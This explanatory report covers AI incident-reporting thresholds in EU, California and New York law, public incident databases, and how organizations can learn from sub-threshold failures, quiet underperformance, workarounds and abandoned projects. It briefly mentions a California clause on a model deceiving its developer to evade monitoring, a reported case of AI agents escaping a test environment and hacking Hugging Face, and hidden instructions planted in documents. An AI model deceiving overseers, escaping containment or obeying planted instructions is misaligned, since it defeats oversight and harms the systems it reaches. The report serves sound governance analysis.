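# How organizations can learn from AI deployment failures too small to report

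## Which AI failures must be reported, and which fall below the line

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority or a shared database when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. The idea comes largely from aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. Since 2024, the European Union and several American states have passed laws that make some AI reports compulsory. These laws cover deaths, serious injuries, damaged infrastructure and a few alarming events at the companies that build the largest models. Most failures of AI at work are far less serious. For example, a tool drafts worse letters than the vendor promised, or a clerk spots an invented figure before a letter goes out. No AI law requires anyone to report such failures, so organizations have to learn from them on their own.

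### Who owes a report in the European Union

Most of the terms used here come from the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chat assistants, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other firms can build it into many different products. Thousands of deployers who have no contact with one another may use the same model. The roles of provider and deployer can overlap. According to *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, an organization that puts its own brand on a chatbot takes on a provider's transparency duties for it, even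 if another company trained the model.

A reporting threshold is the severity or type of event at which a law requires a report to an outside body. The EU's threshold is the "serious incident", which is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

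The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the duty to report and its deadlines. They apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in certain sensitive uses and in certain regulated products. A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The provider has at most 15 days, counted from when it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests across several member states. A provider that does not yet know enough can file an incomplete report and finish it later. It must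 also investigate the incident, and before it tells the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause.

As of December 2026, these Article 73 deadlines may not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter and began to apply on the Act's general start date, August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists the reporting duty as applicable from that day to providers of AI in some regulated products. But the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that decide which systems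 count as high-risk are among those postponed. The duty therefore has little to apply to until they start, and a provider of office software can plausibly treat December 2027 as the date its duty begins. Even after that, a system already in use will come under the Act only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

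One EU reporting duty already applies. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for AI. The Commission treats this duty as separate from Article 73 and leaves it out of its draft guidance on that article, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had promised companies that signed its code of practice a year's grace on enforcement, which ended in August 2026.

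### California, New York and the OECD

California's SB 53, a law of 2025, binds "frontier developers", the companies that train the most advanced models. Its trigger is the "critical safety incident", and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that the term covers:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
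- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a single incident counts as "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion.

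A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also send reports. Very little of this information will reach other organizations. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

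Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's amended RAISE Act adopts California's term and definition. An earlier version tied reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

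An incident in July 2026 showed how high California's reporting threshold is. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state considered the hack below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. If a break-in at another company falls below the threshold, a smaller failure such as an omitted paragraph in a case file falls far below it.

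The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, cannot compel anyone to report, but other institutions build on its definition of an AI incident. Such an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights or legally protected fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The list resembles the EU's but omits the words "serious" and "irreversible", so a minor injury can count as an incident. An injury that someone narrowly prevented does not count, because the definition requires actual harm.

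### Harm done, harm averted and harm that adds up

These thresholds differ in what triggers a report as well as in how severe the harm must be. The EU and OECD definitions depend on the type of harm and require that it has already happened. Most of SB 53 works the same way, with a much higher bar for catastrophic risk, but its deception clause doesn't require any harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) write in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that this clause is the only trigger in the EU law and SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm, apart from a partial exception for the EU's fundamental-rights category.

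The deception clause is not a general rule on near misses, which are errors that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody caught them or by chance. None of the reporting duties in the EU, California or New York explicitly covers near misses, though California and, under its new act, New York cover one class of pre-harm event at frontier developers. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable mechanisms for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a much wider range of terms, including hazards and failure modes, and open a path to federal reporting.

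Gomez and colleagues also looked for what harm-based criteria miss. They built an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents deserve escalation to international bodies, then tested it on ten incidents, some documented and some constructed. The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. It worked less well for individually small harms that add up to a large one, such as the mass spread of non-consensual deepfake images, and it caught these only because one step grouped incidents with a shared root cause. The AI Act and SB 53 contain no such step, although the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require banks to add up computer incidents that share a cause. The omission matters a good deal for general-purpose models, because the same flaw can do slight damage at a great many deployers at once without amounting to a serious incident at any of them.

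SB 53's numerical thresholds are easy to apply, but they leave out medium-sized harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm without approaching 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The EU's terms are harder to apply, because a provider has to work out which obligations protecting fundamental rights apply to it, and what a breach of each would look like in its own data, before it can tell whether it has infringed one.

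### Why public databases do not fill the gap

Voluntary databases use wider definitions. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. An error that a clerk catches in time could qualify, but it is very unlikely to be included because the database draws on published reports, mostly from news and trade media. Volunteers submit these reports through a web form, and editors check them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyzed all 962 incidents that the database held in March 2025, with 4,743 associated reports, in *From Incidents to Insights*. Typical entries ranged from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, as expected in a database built mostly from news coverage.

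Journalists also seldom learn why a system failed. Since 2023, the database's editors have tried to add public statements from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found only 48 incidents with a tagged response. After the effort began, 5.8% of new incidents had one. Other collections also depend on publicity. The OECD's monitor draws on reputable news media, and a third database, AIAAIC, defines an incident as an event that becomes public.

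Deployers and providers could supply information that the press cannot, but they rarely do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the database's founder, attributes this to liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer can obtain a company's frank written account of how its product did harm. Companies do collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but they keep them internal. This argument best fits providers of consumer products. A deployer whose tool merely disappoints has less to fear from a court, and probably stays silent more because nobody has asked it to report.

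### One missing medical note

An invented example shows how the definitions sort failures. Staff at a public housing agency use a vendor's office assistant, which runs on a general-purpose model, to draft 500 tenant case summaries a month. A caseworker looks over each draft, and the repairs manager relies on the summaries to decide whose repair comes first. One month, the model drafts a summary that omits a doctor's note warning that the mold in the tenant's bedroom is dangerous because of the tenant's lung disease.

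Consider four versions of the case. In the first, the caseworker remembers the note and puts it back. In the second, nobody notices, but a contractor has a free day and clears the mold that week anyway. In the third, nobody notices and the repair waits six weeks in the ordinary queue, while the tenant sleeps on the sofa with a cough. In the fourth, the same delay puts the tenant in intensive care. The table assumes that the agency is in the EU, the assistant counts as high-risk, and the postponed rules already apply. For the American laws, it assumes that a frontier developer made the model.

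| Outcome | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 and RAISE "critical safety incident" | OECD "AI incident" | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker restores the note | No | No | No | Eligible as a near harm |
| Nobody notices, repair happens in time | No | No | No | Eligible, if anyone ever finds out |
| Repair comes six weeks late | Probably not, unless the delay breached fundamental-rights obligations | No | Probably, if the tenant's health or legal rights suffered | Eligible |
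| Tenant suffers serious injury | Yes; report within 15 days, or 10 if the tenant dies | No | Yes | Eligible, and likely to enter if the press covers it |

The model made the same mistake in every row. The rows differ in what a caseworker remembered, when a contractor was available and how healthy one tenant's lungs were. The American column is always "no" because an injury to one person through a bad summary involves no stolen weights, no loss of control and nothing close to 50 casualties. The late repair is the hardest row to settle. If the delay amounted to discrimination against a disabled tenant, it could be a serious incident without any lasting injury, but the provider would have to make that judgment, and the facts are in the agency's files. The bottom row also depends on the table's assumption about dates. In December 2026, even the serious injury would probably not trigger a report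 under Article 73, though the separate duty on providers of systemic-risk models might apply if the provider learned of the case.

Lawmakers have a fair reason to base reporting requirements on consequences. No authority could read a report on every slip in every draft, and regulators must attend first to people who have been harmed. But if the agency wants fewer missing notes, it can learn nearly as much from the case in which the caseworker caught the error as from the one that ended in intensive care.

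A sub-threshold failure is a failure of an AI deployment that no rule requires anyone to report. If data-protection or workplace-safety law requires an event to be reported, it is not a sub-threshold failure, even if no AI law requires a report. Sub-threshold failures could take three forms at the housing agency.

**Quiet underperformance** means results that are persistently worse than promised or believed, without any single event that draws attention. For example, the vendor might have promised that summaries would take half the time, but the model omits notes so often that caseworkers reread whole files. They soon adopt a workaround, an informal change that gets the job done without fixing the fault, and paste the medical notes in by hand. The repairs manager then receives good summaries and concludes that the tool works.

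The first two versions of the story are **near misses**. In one, the caseworker restored the note, and in the other, the repair came in time by luck. The caseworker knows about the first, but nobody at the agency knows about the second.

**Abandonment** is an organization's decision to stop building or using an AI system. The agency might let the license lapse after a year because the savings never appeared. If the people who ran the trial then change jobs and leave no record of it, a new manager may buy a similar product built on the same model, and the caseworkers will have to rediscover the problem with the medical notes.

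## Quiet underperformance and the workarounds that hide it

Quiet underperformance depends on managers thinking a system works better than it does. The housing agency keeps paying for its assistant, and may buy more of it, because its managers judge the assistant by summaries that caseworkers have corrected.

### Where quiet underperformance begins and ends

An outage is easy to tell apart from quiet underperformance because when the assistant stops responding, every caseworker knows within minutes and somebody calls the vendor. A near miss is a single event, whereas quiet underperformance describes results over months. Quiet underperformance can include hundreds of near misses, but it can also occur without any dangerous drafts, for instance when drafts are so badly organized that caseworkers rewrite them.

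Quiet underperformance is harder to distinguish from a disappointing result that has been measured accurately. Suppose the agency times the work properly, finds that the assistant saves a quarter of what the vendor promised, and renews the license because that saving is still worth the price. The tool performs as poorly as before, but the manager now knows this and used the right figure to decide. The same product can therefore be a case of quiet underperformance at one agency but not at another where the manager knows how little it saves.

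Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, defines this idea formally. A measurement is blind to a type of failure if it gives the same reading when the system is failing as when it is healthy, and no other signal reveals the difference. The blindness is structural if no available signal could expose the failure, and incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody uses it. The agency's blindness is incidental, because someone with the case files could count the missing notes in an afternoon. Bajaj also classified 36 AI incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, and judged 53% of them silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review weeks or months later. The sample is small. It also includes only incidents that eventually became public, and the silent share is probably higher among failures that stay inside an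 organization.

### Harmful workarounds and sensible ones

Much of what researchers know about workarounds comes from hospitals, particularly from bar-code systems for giving medication. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software raises an alert if they don't match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed 29 of them along with pharmacists and managers, sat in on staff meetings, helped one hospital analyze how the process could fail, and examined a month of computer logs from four hospitals.

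Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes on doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others scanned one package several times when a dose needed several packages, assuming the tablets were identical. The researchers traced the workarounds to 31 types of cause, most of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, labels reminding nurses to scan covered the bar codes on some packages, batteries died, and carts didn't fit through doors.

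The logs showed that nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they charted. But a scan of the copy on the doorjamb looks like a proper scan in the log, and Koppel and colleagues caution that their override figures don't measure how common workarounds are. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues sent trained observers to accompany 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being observed, but not exactly what was being recorded. The observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 administrations. The two percentages come from different countries and years and use different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure what logs miss, but it does suggest that an organization relying on logs could miss many workarounds.

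Van der Veen and colleagues found that workload was the factor most strongly associated with workarounds. On wards with six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high as on wards with five or fewer, after adjustment for other factors (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). An earlier analysis of the same observations linked workarounds with medication errors. Both results are associations, and a busy ward could plausibly produce more workarounds and more errors without one causing the other.

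Some workarounds are good practice. Koppel and colleagues describe them as potentially beneficial, neutral or dangerous for the patient, and a nurse who gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan it may be right to do so. But the scan is a useful check. In one year, alerts at the four East Coast hospitals apparently led staff to change their planned action 23,828 times. A nurse who routinely scans the barcode on the doorjamb loses that check on every round.

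Even researchers find it hard to say what counts as a workaround. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of the research, sometimes had to classify an act by its cause. For example, it counted skipping a wristband check as a workaround when the time the check took was an obstacle to giving the medication. Information-systems researchers disagree about motive in a similar way. Some studies treat workarounds as disobedience, while *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of the invisible labor behind one organization's AI, explores them as a way people fit an adaptable tool to their work.

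You can distinguish harmful workarounds from sensible ones fairly well by asking whether the workaround keeps whatever protection the official step provided, and whether anyone who could fix the underlying fault finds out about it.

Suppose a clerk at the housing agency rereads every source file before approving a summary. If the agency's instructions require this, the clerk is following procedure, and the agency should count the time as part of using the tool. If the clerk started doing it after two bad drafts and told nobody, it is a workaround. It protects tenants well, and the agency would be foolish to forbid it, but it also hides the fault from the manager. A colleague who rereads only the files of tenants with known health problems has made a reasonable local adaptation that saves time but will fail for a tenant whose illness appears only in a letter. A third clerk opens and closes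 each file without reading it so that the system records a review. This clerk has removed the protection and hidden its removal, much like the nurse with the bar code on the doorjamb.

### How fixing the problem conceals it

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) explains why competent, conscientious people keep quiet about faults. The researchers observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and later interviewed 12 nurses. They chose every hospital except the first for its reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors. The other 166 were "problems", their term for anything that stops a worker from carrying out a task as planned, such as missing supplies or information, or broken equipment.

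For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause, and although they even counted telling someone about the problem, only 7% of responses qualified. In one typical case, a night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, along with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit was now short, and nobody told the staff responsible for linen.

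The nurses had several reasons to stop there. They had little time, and following up a problem would have taken them away from patients. Seven of nine nurses who discussed it said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. Of those interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone. Speaking up could also make them look incompetent. When nurses did need help, they tended to ask people they were close to rather than the people best placed to correct the cause. Each fix also took time and energy that the nurse might have used to prevent the next failure. Tucker and Edmondson put the average loss at 33 minutes per eight-hour shift.

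The same sequence can occur at the housing agency. A caseworker with other files waiting pastes in the missing doctor's note and sends the summary on, and the repairs manager counts it as a success for the tool. Nobody tells the vendor or the employee who configured the assistant, so the next draft has the same fault and the caseworker fixes it by hand again. After a few months, new recruits learn to paste in missing material as a normal part of writing summaries.

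Omissions in AI drafts are harder to notice than missing hospital linen. The nurse could see the empty shelf, but a fluent summary can leave out the doctor's note without showing a gap. In Tucker and Edmondson's terms, older equipment mostly produced problems, which people can't avoid noticing, while the AI tool produces errors, which they tend to miss. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that quiet AI failures look plausible, build up over time and weaken the habits that would have caught them. They call one part of this "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. After fifty good drafts, a caseworker may stop rereading. The tool then appears to save even more time, while omissions start to reach the repairs manager. The article offers a framework rather than new data, so how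 quickly this happens in a real office is still unknown.

The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study had some reason not to report every missing pillowcase, since reporting takes time too and some faults take less effort to work around than to fix. But a manager can't make that comparison without knowing how often the fault occurs. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that a 200-bed hospital loses nursing time worth $256,000 a year. They argued that fixing the causes could pay for itself, but did not test a program for doing so.

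### What rechecking costs the housing agency

Suppose a caseworker used to spend 24 minutes writing a summary, and the assistant cuts this to 12, as the vendor promised. At 500 summaries a month, the agency saves 100 hours. The manager reports this figure, which is correct for drafting time alone.

But the caseworkers also spend 9 minutes per summary rereading the file and pasting in what is missing. They do this in the case-file system, which doesn't link that time to the assistant. The true saving is 3 minutes per summary, not 12, which comes to 25 hours over 500 summaries. The caseworkers spend the other 75 hours checking and completing the summaries.

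More generally, if a draft saves *s* minutes, a recheck takes *c* minutes, and staff recheck a share *p* of *N* drafts, the net saving is *N*(*s* − *pc*) minutes. With *s* at 12 and *c* at 9, rechecking half the drafts would leave a saving of 62.5 hours. If staff rechecked every draft, the agency would break even at 12 minutes per recheck. At 13 minutes, it would lose more than 8 hours a month while the report still showed 100 hours saved.

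The formula leaves out quality. If the caseworkers reread only half the files, the agency gains 37.5 hours but may miss omissions that delay a sick tenant's repair. They may also spend some of the 9 minutes catching mistakes that people made when they wrote summaries by hand, in which case the rereading improves on the old summaries as well as making up for the tool's faults. The manager can weigh these effects only if someone has recorded the 9 minutes.

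An average can also mislead by hiding differences between workers. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, cites earlier field evidence from customer support in which AI raised productivity on average, with much larger gains for novices and small or negligible gains for highly experienced workers. The agency's newest caseworker might save 10 minutes a summary while its most senior one loses time on every draft. The study treats judging whether an output is good enough to reuse, and when to go back to other sources, as a central part of working with AI. An organization that counts only drafting time leaves out this work.

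Colleagues may not see this work either. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) analyzed what workers told Anthropic's model Claude about using AI. The workers tended to protect signs of their own voice and of where the work came from, but they let signs of effort, attention and uncertainty disappear from output that was otherwise acceptable. The researchers did not watch them at work, but the finding fits the agency well, because a finished summary looks the same whether the caseworker spent 9 minutes checking it or accepted it at a glance.

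### Believed speed and measured speed

If the manager asks the caseworkers how much time the assistant saves, their answer may be wrong. The best-known evidence for caution is a trial that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the programmers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The programmers knew this work extremely well, yet they thought AI was speeding them up, as *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out.

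The slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble judging how long each task took. METR thought AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

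The trials therefore don't show that AI slows people down today, and figures for programmers are weak evidence about caseworkers. The first trial's finding of a mismatch between belief and measurement has held up better. In notes on a later survey, METR (2026) still warns that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately, though it considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence. People can also err in the pessimistic direction. A caseworker who had to repair a terrible draft this morning may well underrate the tool.

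A deployer can use the same design at less expense. The agency could take 40 incoming files, toss a coin for each to decide whether the caseworker uses the assistant, and time all the work up to the approved summary, including the rereading. Assigning the files instead of letting caseworkers choose them would avoid some of the selection that spoiled METR's second trial. Forty files would give only a rough estimate, but they could probably reveal a gap as large as the one between 3 and 12 minutes if summaries don't vary too much in length.

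### Why organizations don't look

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most thorough recent account of these difficulties. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. It gives the total attendance as over 250, though its figures for the separate workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with passages from the 87 papers.

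They arrived at six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply these to the housing agency.

| Category | Question it answers | Example at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of drafts that include every medical note |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistently available? | Outages and response times |
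| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Minutes spent rereading, and text that caseworkers add |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Hidden instructions in a document that a tenant submits |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Lawful handling of tenants' health data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Longer waits for sick tenants across the city |

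Operational monitoring could show no problems for a month while caseworkers rewrote every draft. The agency's problem would show up under functionality and human factors, where Rao and colleagues also found basic gaps. Workshop participants described a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare a model's output against, and asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline before deployment. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

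Participants repeatedly complained about incentives. Some said suppliers have no reason to build monitoring unless customers want to pay for it. Others said that nobody rewards people for reporting incidents, and that an organization sometimes gains by withholding information that would help others but make the organization itself look bad. Monitoring also costs money and needs expertise that many organizations lack. At the housing agency, a manager who championed the assistant would have to spend part of the budget to learn that it saves 25 hours instead of 100.

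Organizational culture can discourage checking even when nobody intends to hide anything. Participants criticized developers' habit of moving fast in high-stakes fields. One also complained that approval for a simple field study can take months, by which time the product may have changed. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to find. For example, drafting time is easier to study than rereading time because the software records it automatically.

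Rao and colleagues' findings on visibility explain why no single party has all the information. Developers often don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and tells them. Deployers can't see inside the model or the vendor's application, and may not know which AI tools their staff use on personal accounts. At the housing agency, the vendor may have a record of the original draft, while the caseworker knows what was wrong with it and the manager sees the corrected version.

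These findings come from a selection of papers and from near-verbatim notes on the views of people who chose to attend workshops. They show which obstacles practitioners recognize, but can't show how many organizations face each one or which matters most.

### Could automated monitoring replace staff reports?

If staff are too busy to report faults and misjudge their own speed, it may seem better not to rely on their reports. Software could compare every draft with its source file, including the drafts that a tired caseworker only skims, and current models read well enough to make this a serious proposal. Reporting also burdens staff. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

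*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers resolved incidents faster when automated monitors had detected them than when people had reported them, partly because the monitors' alerts often linked to troubleshooting guides. Teams had to reassign 9.3% of the incidents that monitors detected, compared with 14.3% of those that people reported.

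Monitors missed much of what went wrong. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The monitors also raised more false alarms for generative AI (11.0% against 3.8%). Many of these monitors were adapted from tools designed for other software. Users often had to identify what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, in which the service returns bad content without any technical error.

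Monitors have probably improved since the 38.3% was measured, because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview and the data end in early 2024. The figure also comes from a provider with a far larger engineering staff than most deployers have. It covers only recorded incidents, and most quiet underperformance is never recorded. Even when people record a minor fault, it may wait to be fixed. Low-severity generative AI incidents took much longer to resolve than the others because engineers gave them low priority.

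In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic research, including vendors' own claims. Most approaches monitor the model's output, and none of the sources covered an entire production system. Monitoring could still work better than this record suggests, but a deployer who buys a monitoring tool today usually has little independent evidence that it works.

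Workarounds can also hide errors from the monitor if it examines only finished summaries, which caseworkers have already corrected. The agency could avoid this by saving each original draft and automatically comparing it with the version the caseworker approves. Frequent insertions of medical notes would then stand out within weeks, without anyone filling in a form. This comparison would take little effort and would answer a good part of the objection. It would still miss the 9 minutes a caseworker spends rereading a file and finding nothing wrong, and it couldn't distinguish necessary corrections from stylistic preferences.

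The hospital logs had the same limitation. They recorded overrides well, but Koppel and colleagues learned about the bar codes on doorjambs from observation, interviews, staff meetings and analysis of possible failures. Staff may also know why a fault matters. A monitor could flag that a letter is missing from 30 summaries, and a caseworker could explain that the repairs manager uses that letter to decide who cannot wait.

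Better monitoring should therefore reduce what the agency asks its staff to report. Software can count omissions and edits more consistently than people can, so caseworkers would only need to explain what they do outside the system and how much time it takes. If the agency buys the monitor and stops asking caseworkers about that work, it will probably count altered drafts accurately but still believe that it saves 100 hours a month.

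## AI projects that are abandoned without a record

Suppose the housing agency times the rereading, learns that its assistant saves 25 hours a month instead of 100, and decides the license isn't worth the price. The caseworkers go back to writing summaries by hand. Ending the trial harms nobody, and no AI law requires the agency to report it, so a year later the invoices may be the only record of the trial.

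### What counts as abandonment

An organization can abandon an AI system at any stage. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) use "abandonment" to cover both a team giving up while collecting data and an office switching off a tool after five years. They call a decision not to build a proposed system "non-development". An organization that buys its AI makes much the same decision when it turns a product down.

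When an organization stops an AI system, it is often hard to tell at first whether it has abandoned the system or suspended it, perhaps temporarily. Malta halted a video surveillance program called Safe City, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh left all three out of their count of abandoned systems, and they found so many similar cases that they consider revival a likely outcome.

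The word "decision" in the definition is hard to apply when a project fades away. For example, a deputy director at the housing agency might champion a pilot and then take a job elsewhere. Her successor has other priorities, the meetings stop, and the license expires. If somebody with authority over the budget saw the renewal notice and ignored it, the agency abandoned the pilot, because letting the license lapse is a decision even if nobody holds a meeting about it. If the notice went to the deputy director's old inbox, nobody made a decision, and the definition doesn't strictly apply.

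An agency should treat both versions as abandonment and record that nobody made the decision. Weak sponsorship is a common problem. In Chappidi and Singh's survey of AI practitioners, insufficient support from leaders contributed to five of the 12 abandonments, although the survey doesn't show how many of those leaders had left.

### When stopping is the right result

Chappidi and Singh consider abandonment neither good nor bad in itself. It can spare an organization a tool that doesn't work, treats people unfairly or costs too much to maintain, but it can also waste a well-designed tool that ran into practical difficulties.

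Teams usually waste less time and money when they abandon a project early. One team in the survey wanted to flag fishing operations with a high risk of labor abuses. It had no reliable record of which operations were abusive, so it could not measure what it wanted to predict, and it stopped while still defining the problem. The developers of an algorithm that was supposed to predict criminality faced a similar difficulty but gave up only after building it.

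Five of the survey's 17 cases were projects that the respondents thought their organizations should have dropped but didn't. One respondent had warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". An organization that has never abandoned an AI project may therefore have chosen its projects well, or it may have continued some that it should have dropped.

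### Public reasons and private reasons

Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 academic papers, news articles, industry reports and civil society resources to find out why organizations abandon AI projects, and sorted the reasons into six categories. They then looked for those reasons in two sets of real cases.

Chappidi and Singh took their public cases from AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies that held 2,109 entries in October 2025. The repository has a field for how the developer or deployer responded, and in 143 entries that field included a word such as "suspension", "scrapped" or "withdrawal". They discarded 52 of these, either because the incident didn't really involve an AI system or because the organization had only changed the system or had brought it back. That left 91 cases from 2016 to 2025. In 77 of them, the system was already in use when the organization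 dropped it.

For the private cases, the researchers recruited practitioners through professional networks, mailing lists and workshops. After they removed people without a relevant role, 28 respondents remained. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects, five that they thought should have ended, and 23 that they considered justified.

| Category | Examples of reasons | Public cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
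|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, misinformation | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, employees or activists | 48 or 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability, copyright | 38 or 37 | 1 |
| Development challenges | Poor data, weak performance, no agreed test of success | 26 or 23 | 14 |
| Organizational dynamics | New priorities, no sponsor, badly scoped project | 3 or 10 | 9 |
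| Resource constraints | Cost, time, missing expertise | 4 | 9 |

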